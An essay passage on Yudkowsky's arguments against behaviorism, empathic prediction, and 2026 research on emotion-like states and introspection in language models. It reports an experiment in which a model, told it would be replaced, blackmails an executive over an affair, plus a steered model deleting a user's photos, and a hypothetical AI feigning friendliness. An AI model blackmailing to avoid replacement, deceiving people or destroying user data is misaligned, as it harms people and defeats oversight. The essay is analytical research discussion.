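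So 95% is a fair figure for pigeons and rats under good conditions but too high for people in general. It also measures how well a line fits after the researcher has chosen *a* and *b* to suit the data, which is easier than predicting choices in advance.

Even if the matching law fit the data perfectly, it would not help with the example of the tied hands. The law predicts how often a subject will choose each of two options that the experimenter has provided, so it can't be used to predict that a man who has never bitten anyone may be about to bite.

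The critic then turned to behavior outside the laboratory and said that the defender had no idea what people in the defender's own street would do next. The defender answered that physicists can't predict the path of a billiard ball either if someone has secretly put bumps in the table, and nobody blames physics for that. That's a reasonable excuse for a theory with no rival, but behaviorism has one. An onlooker who sees a stranger punched in the nose can make a decent guess at what he will do next, despite knowing no more than the behaviorist about his history of rewards.

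### Timing a mental process

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post thought that psychologists had no answer to Skinner until experiments on mental rotation showed that behavior could reveal what happens in the mind. In Shepard and Metzler's original experiment, eight adults judged 1,600 pairs of line drawings. Each drawing showed ten cubes joined into an arm with three right-angled bends. In half of the pairs, the objects had the same shape, but one was rotated 0 to 180 degrees relative to the other. In the other half, one object was a mirror image, so no rotation could make them match. The subjects pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different".

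The subjects answered correctly about 97% of the time. When the objects were the same and faced the same way, they took about a second to answer. When the objects were turned 180 degrees from each other, they took four to six seconds, depending on the person. Shepard and Metzler put the average speed of the supposed mental rotation at roughly 60 degrees a second.

A behaviorist could treat the steady rise in response time as a law connecting stimulus and response. But many of the objects differed by a rotation in depth, and the drawings were flat, so the angle that predicts the response time isn't on the paper. The subjects had to work it out, and nobody had ever rewarded them for taking longer over larger angles.

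The experiment is good evidence of a gradual process, but it doesn't prove that the subjects were looking at a picture in their heads. A system that stored the corners of the object as a list of coordinates and updated them in small steps would also take longer over larger angles. Still, the hypothesis predicts how much longer each extra degree should take, while "He's angry" makes no numerical prediction of that kind.

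### Rainbows, gnomes and phlogiston

Premise 3 is also Yudkowsky's general rule for denying that something exists. He thinks the behaviorists copied the denials, which were the visible part of earlier scientific successes, but not the accurate predictions that had made the denials work.

His main comparison is with rainbows and gnomes. *Explaining vs. Explaining Away*, also on Read the Sequences, is partly a reply to Keats, who complained in *Lamia* that philosophy would empty the "gnomed mine" and unweave the rainbow. Yudkowsky distinguishes explaining something from explaining it away by asking what causes the belief in it. He believes he is wearing socks because light bounces off them into his eyes, so the explanation of his belief includes the socks. A traveler who sees a mirage believes in a lake, but the full explanation of that belief includes no lake, so the lake is explained away.

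Any plausible explanation of why people believe the man with the bleeding nose is angry involves some state of his body that reddens his face, raises his voice and makes him look for a way to hit back, so anger is like the rainbow. The explanation doesn't involve an immaterial soul, so a soul would be like the gnomes, and Watson was entitled to reject it. But he was wrong to reject inner states such as anger along with it.

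The rule gives a necessary but not sufficient condition for discarding something. A physicist with unlimited computing power could predict an airplane's flight from its particles without using the idea of a wing, but Yudkowsky doesn't conclude that there are no wings. Similarly, a complete account of the man's neurons would let us predict his revenge without the word "anger", but he would still be angry.

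Chemists had good reason to reject phlogiston, the substance that burning materials were thought to give off. If metals gave it off, they should get lighter as they burn, but they get heavier. Lavoisier's theory that they take up oxygen predicted this gain. Chemists could therefore predict more after replacing phlogiston, whereas a psychologist who stops using anger to explain behavior, and has nothing to replace it, can predict less.

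*Technological Tactics of an Avian Assassin* (Association for Behavior Analysis International, 2025) says that behavior analysts like leaving feelings out of their explanations because doing so supports an objective science and effective technology. That may be true, and it matters to people who use the technology, but it doesn't meet Yudkowsky's condition, because a method can be very good at changing behavior in a clinic and still be worse than common sense at predicting it elsewhere.

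Yudkowsky answers the behaviorists' reaction to Freud and the dualists with his slogan "reversed stupidity is not intelligence". To be wrong 99.99% of the time on yes-or-no questions, a person would need to know the answers, so reversing what ordinary fools believe won't reveal the truth. Flying saucer cults, for example, would form whether or not aliens had visited, so their existence is hardly evidence either way.

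*Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information* qualifies this. Suppose an archaeologist reports that the Zulus are descended from Australian aborigines. The claim is so odd that you might think she has found evidence for it. If you then learn that her church has always taught it, you should pay less attention to her report. This can cancel the support her report gave, but it can't make the claim less likely than it was before she spoke. Similarly, a psychologist who had seen many bad psychoanalytic theories could reasonably discount the next one. But nobody had learned from Freud that people get angry, so the bad theories were no reason to doubt it.

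Yudkowsky groups behaviorism with Objectivism, Ayn Rand's philosophy, as one of the great historical lessons against "rationalism", by which he means mistaking something that often goes with being rational for rationality itself. The behaviorists mistook denying things for rationality. Yudkowsky doesn't say what Rand's followers mistook for it, so the comparison adds little to his argument. The comparison is also slightly awkward because Locke, who made the point about reinforcers, was a follower of Rand, and Econlib's blogger first read it in *The Ayn Rand Lexicon*. By Yudkowsky's own slogan, Locke's point is no weaker for this connection to Rand.

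### The man who fears ghosts he doesn't believe in

Alexander has a harder case for the rule. A man knows that there are no ghosts, and says so, but is uncomfortable in a haunted house. If his head contains a single variable for belief in ghosts, it seems to be zero when he is talking to fellow skeptics and one when he is running from a creaky staircase at midnight. Alexander thinks there is no such variable. Saying "I don't believe in ghosts" gets reinforced because it makes the man feel intelligent and modern, and staying near the staircase gets punished because it makes him afraid.

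Yudkowsky's rule permits this. The single belief predicts badly, since whichever value you give it, the man will surprise you in one of the two places. Alexander's replacement predicts better, but it discards that inner state by relying on two others, fear and a feeling of being intelligent.

It's also doubtful that he has got rid of the belief. If someone on the staircase at midnight offered the man a bet that no ghost would appear before morning, he would probably take it and then leave quickly. An observer would need his disbelief to predict the bet and his fear to predict that he would leave.

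Anger might need the same treatment. The man who hits back at once is flushed and hardly thinking, while the man who phones the hotel two months later has planned it and may be quite calm when he calls. If a psychologist could predict both of them better with two separate states, he could drop "anger" under the rule.

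## Predicting by empathy, and why AI needs more

Yudkowsky thinks the belief that a subject is angry is justified because it helps with prediction, but he denies that it is like any other scientific hypothesis. He compares "The subject is angry, even though I can't read his mind" with the claim that a hydrogen atom contains an electron. Nobody sees the anger or the electron, and both ideas help with prediction. But physicists can use equations for the electron to calculate the colors of light that hydrogen gives off, while nobody has such equations for anger. A computer, or a student with no feel for electrons, can do the physicists' calculation and get the same answer.

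People instead predict what an angry man will do by empathic inference, using their own brains as a stand-in for his. In *Humans in Funny Suits*, Yudkowsky considers the objection that we don't assume other people are just like us. You may be sad while he is angry, and you may think his beliefs are nonsense, but you still run a faint copy of his anger and beliefs on your own brain, which has the same machinery. You don't model his brain cell by cell, and Yudkowsky thinks a system that complex would take "scientific lifetimes" to unravel if it weren't like you. He traces the similarity to sexual reproduction. Children mix the genes of two parents, so complex organs wouldn't fit together unless both parents had the same basic design.

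An algorithmic hypothesis is a claim about a mind stated exactly enough for a computer to derive its predictions. The matching law is one, because a computer given the two payoff rates, the sensitivity and the bias can calculate how an animal will divide its responses. "He's angry" isn't, because the person who says it may predict very well but can't write out the circuit that produced the prediction. Yudkowsky imagines a relaxed behaviorism that would admit every algorithmic hypothesis about the mind and nothing else. It would keep much of cognitive science but exclude anger, and he thinks that would be a mistake.

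### Two black boxes

His reason is that your anger and the subject's are two black boxes, systems whose outputs you can observe but whose workings you don't understand. When you say that the subject is angry, you suppose that he will act much as your own anger would make you act. You can check how often two boxes give the same output, so you can apply probability theory to them without understanding how either works.

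Coal miners used canaries in much the same way. Carbon monoxide poisons canaries by the same mechanism as people, only faster, so miners could rely on the bird without knowing any chemistry. But they had to keep carrying canaries until someone understood the gas well enough to build a detector.

A psychologist who relied only on his own anger might see whatever he hoped to see. Yudkowsky describes the usual precaution. One panel of raters judges how angry each provocation is likely to make a person, and a second, independent panel judges how angry each response is. Neither panel knows the purpose of the experiment. In Yudkowsky's terms, the psychologist has replaced his own anger box with many others, and because every box is noisy, several give a steadier reading than one. Yudkowsky grants that the raters are less precise than a voltmeter but thinks they are good enough for repeatable experiments.

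Here is an example with invented numbers. A psychologist runs ten trials, each with two subjects who suffer different provocations. The first panel picks the provocation that should make a person angrier. The second sees only what the subjects did afterward and picks the one who seems angrier. Suppose that the panels will pick the same subject 80% of the time if the raters' anger is a good guide to the subjects' anger, and 50% of the time if it is no guide at all. Each agreement then multiplies the odds that it is a good guide by 1.6 (80 divided by 50), and each disagreement multiplies them by 0.4 (20 divided by 50). Starting from even odds, the possible results include these:

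| Trials in which the panels agree | Odds that raters' anger is a good guide | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 1.6⁹ × 0.4 ≈ 27 to 1 | 96% |
| 7 of 10 | 1.6⁷ × 0.4³ ≈ 1.7 to 1 | 63% |
| 5 of 10 | 1.6⁵ × 0.4⁵ ≈ 1 to 9 | 10% |

The hypothesis can gain or lose a great deal of support, although nothing in the calculation describes what happens in anybody's brain. But the psychologist had to choose the 80% himself, whereas a real theory of anger would supply it. Nine agreements in ten trials also wouldn't show that the boxes work alike inside. They might differ on the eleventh, and the psychologist would have no theory for predicting when that would happen.

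### "Magical"

A programmer has to explain the inner states that a psychologist can leave unexplained, because a program has no person inside it to fill in the missing steps. Yudkowsky asks whether someone who predicts angry people well could write an angry computer program. In AI, he says, a concept you can't compute is at best a placeholder for a theory you don't have yet. This is why he and Herreshoff adopted the rule of saying "magical" for such concepts.

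Suppose two designers plan a program that reads a complaint, notices that the customer is angry and offers a refund. If they know how to compute the refund but not how to detect the anger, under the rule they must say that the program "magically notices" it. Without the rule they might not see the gap, because they notice anger effortlessly themselves and the description sounds complete. Unlike the behaviorists' ban on mental words, the rule lets designers keep using "notices" as long as they admit that they haven't yet explained it.

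Empathy can also mislead designers about how a finished AI will behave. In *Detached Lever Fallacy*, Yudkowsky points out that people tend to return hatred for hatred and kindness for kindness, and that game theory suggests why evolution would favor this. An AI that has low status, or doesn't get what it feels entitled to, won't start hating its programmers unless something in its design makes it do so. A description of the fallacy that circulates on LessWrong repeats the post's example of people expecting an AI to get angry if punched in the nose, a human response that other possible minds need not share.

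Humans also don't simply absorb whatever they encounter. Yudkowsky gives the example of children who grow up among speakers of a makeshift mixture of languages. The children end up speaking a language with a proper grammar, although the speech around them had none. Someone who knew only what the children had heard could not have predicted this.

An AI without human emotions could be very good at predicting people who have them. In *Sympathetic Minds*, from January 2009, Yudkowsky separates empathy, a way of predicting others, from sympathy, such as wincing when someone else winces. He thinks humans predict others with their own brains because they have nothing better. An AI could use some of its computing power to run a separate model of a person, built on different algorithms if those worked better, and keep the model's states separate from its own.

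Yudkowsky imagines a machine that wants only to make paperclips but is still too weak to ignore people. It would study how people react and do whatever made them like it. It might smile when it made paperclips, for example, because people like those who smile. Someone predicting the machine by empathy would mistake the smile for friendliness, and the machine would have predicted that reaction without feeling anything itself.

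A reader of *Humans in Funny Suits* complained that "beware of assuming aliens are like you" is weak advice, because it can only make people less certain. It would help more to know how the assumption fails, and researchers have begun to find this out for language models.

### Machines trained on human text

In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote as if programmers would have to write an AI's emotional reactions "line by line". Developers of language models instead train a large network to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, most of it by humans, and then train it further to answer as a helpful assistant. The text describes many people who hit back when punched, and a network will predict their next words better if it can tell an angry character from a calm one.

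Yudkowsky treated writing a program that can devise complex revenges as a test of understanding. People have now built language models that can do this, although nobody knows how the models do it. A computer can derive the predictions, but the model itself is another black box.

One LessWrong reader used this history to answer somebody who had applied the fallacy to present-day AI. The reader argued that it is also an error to refuse to recognize human properties in imitations of humans that have acquired them, and that the characters a language model plays are not AIs picked at random from all possible designs. This is a fair objection to anyone who cites the 2008 essays as proof that a language model can't have anything like anger. But it doesn't show which properties the imitations have acquired. A network could produce an angry man's words by a different process, so researchers have to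 examine the network's internal workings to find out.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions without naming the emotion, and recorded its internal activity as it processed them. For each emotion, they averaged the activity and subtracted the average across all the emotions to get a vector, a pattern of activity characteristic of that emotion. The vectors responded to more than emotional words. When a user claimed to feel great after taking Tylenol, the "terrified" vector was more active for a dose of 8,000 milligrams than for 1,000.

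The researchers then added vectors to the model's activity, a technique called steering. In one test, an early version of the model played an AI that was about to be replaced and had learned that the executive responsible was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Adding a little of the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and subtracting the same amount lowered it to zero.

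Anger had a less regular effect. A small amount of the "angry" vector made blackmail more common, but a large amount made the model tell the whole company about the affair, which left it nothing to threaten him with. Anyone who has been furious could have predicted that, so empathic inference works here to some extent. It would do worse at predicting that the "happy" and "sad" vectors both made blackmail less common.

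The vectors also differ from a man's anger in ways that empathy wouldn't suggest. They mostly track whichever emotion matters for the next few words, and the same vectors represent the emotions of the user, the assistant and characters in a story. Yudkowsky's subject has to carry something in his body for two months before he makes his phone call, whereas a language model can recompute the emotion from the earlier text when needed. Sofroniew and colleagues call what they found "functional emotions" and say that it does not imply that the model feels anything.

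Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, think even this name is too strong. Fear in a person narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and they count these changes as part of the emotion. They see no such changes in Claude, whose computation has the same structure at every step, and conclude that it has learned concepts of emotions. The distinction between having emotions and having concepts of them is sound, but a fixed structure doesn't show which of these Claude has, because the same network can weigh its input very differently in different contexts. Sofroniew and colleagues mainly measured what the model wrote and chose, so their results can't rule out the changes that Goldenberg and Gross are looking for.

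### Asking the model

The behaviorists wouldn't take "I'm angry" as an observation of anger, since the psychologist only observes someone saying it. This caution suits language models, which were trained on many people's descriptions of their feelings and can produce such descriptions whatever is going on inside them.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models' reports depend on their internal states. He added the pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, to a model's activity and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. The best models he tested, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time when he injected it at the right place and strength. They sometimes reported the injection before the concept had affected their writing, so they can't have inferred it from their own words. Lindsey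 calls the ability "highly unreliable" and makes no claim about experience.

Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, got a more negative result with three smaller models. While the models did neutral tasks, he added a pattern that earlier researchers had identified with pain, then asked what had changed. The largest model named pain in none of 2,880 trials with an added pattern, and the other two almost never named it more often than chance would predict given their altered answers. Yet a simple classifier reading the models' internal activity could tell pain from sadness with 98–100% accuracy. The state also affected the largest model's behavior. When it had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80–83% of trials with the pain pattern and 16–29% with the sadness pattern.

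A methodological behaviorist would have been right to distrust these reports, but one who also refused to consider the inner state would have missed the best available clue to what would happen to the photographs.

The label "pain" also needs some caution. Ferrara steered models with the pain pattern and had them complete the words "I feel:". They produced words such as "guilty" and "worthless", and none of the 160 completions mentioned physical pain. The reader in 2012 hoped to avoid this kind of mistake by calling a hidden variable X.

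Adding a pattern puts a model in an unnatural situation, as Lindsey admits. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) instead tracked states that arose in ordinary conversation. They trained probes, which estimate a state from a model's internal activity, for happiness and three other states in eight models, and after each turn they asked the model to rate itself from 0 to 9. Even where the ratings were reliably related to the state before the question, that state accounted for only about 2% of their variation on average. The state just after the question accounted for 13.6%, because the question had shifted the state. A question about the length of the last answer shifted it just as much. Unlike the old introspectionists, Martorell and Bianchi had a second way to check a report, and it showed that the ratings mostly did not measure the state before the question, which is what people wanted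 to know.

People's reports about their own minds aren't fully reliable either. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence on models' self-knowledge as mixed and mentions classic experiments in which people confidently gave reasons for their choices that demonstrably weren't the causes.

### A behaviorist account of deep learning

A 2026 essay defending radical behaviorism goes further and argues that behaviorism explains these systems better than cognitive psychology does. On this account, a network's output is its overt behavior and the activity of its hidden layers is covert behavior, much as Skinner counted thinking as behavior. A prompt is a set of cues for particular responses. Each word the model produces becomes a cue for the next, so a long answer is a chain of responses. Training repeatedly adjusts the network to reduce its errors, and so serves the same function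 as the law of effect, the principle behind Skinner's kind of conditioning. New sentences come from recombining a vast number of learned associations. With enough capacity, the network also learns abstract rules, because these reduce its errors more efficiently than surface patterns do.

The comparison is closest for reinforcement learning, in which a system tries something and receives a reward. It is looser for the first stage of training, in which the network is given the correct next word and adjusts toward it, rather than acting and receiving a reward.

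The essay also says that language models have refuted Chomsky's claim that language is too complex for associative learning. Language models do show that a system can learn grammar without having it built in, although from far more words than any child hears, but this doesn't show that the system contains only a record of past rewards. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise accepts that reinforcement learning is behaviorist in its formal structure, but argues that behaviorism leaves out the internal representations that make human learning flexible.

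According to the essay, it is futile to work out exactly which structure in a network produced a given behavior, because training could have produced the same behavior through a different structure. This resembles Skinner's argument for leaving out inner states, the link between environment and behavior.

Sofroniew and colleagues used steering to break that chain. They changed only the model's inner state, keeping its training and the prompt the same, and the blackmail rate rose from 22% to 72%. A law based only on training and prompts would have given 22% both times. A follower of Skinner could answer that adding a steering vector is like giving a rat a drug, and that Skinner never denied that physical changes in an animal alter its behavior. But the researchers expected more blackmail because they knew which inner state they had changed, and they could not have learned that from any record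 of the model's past.
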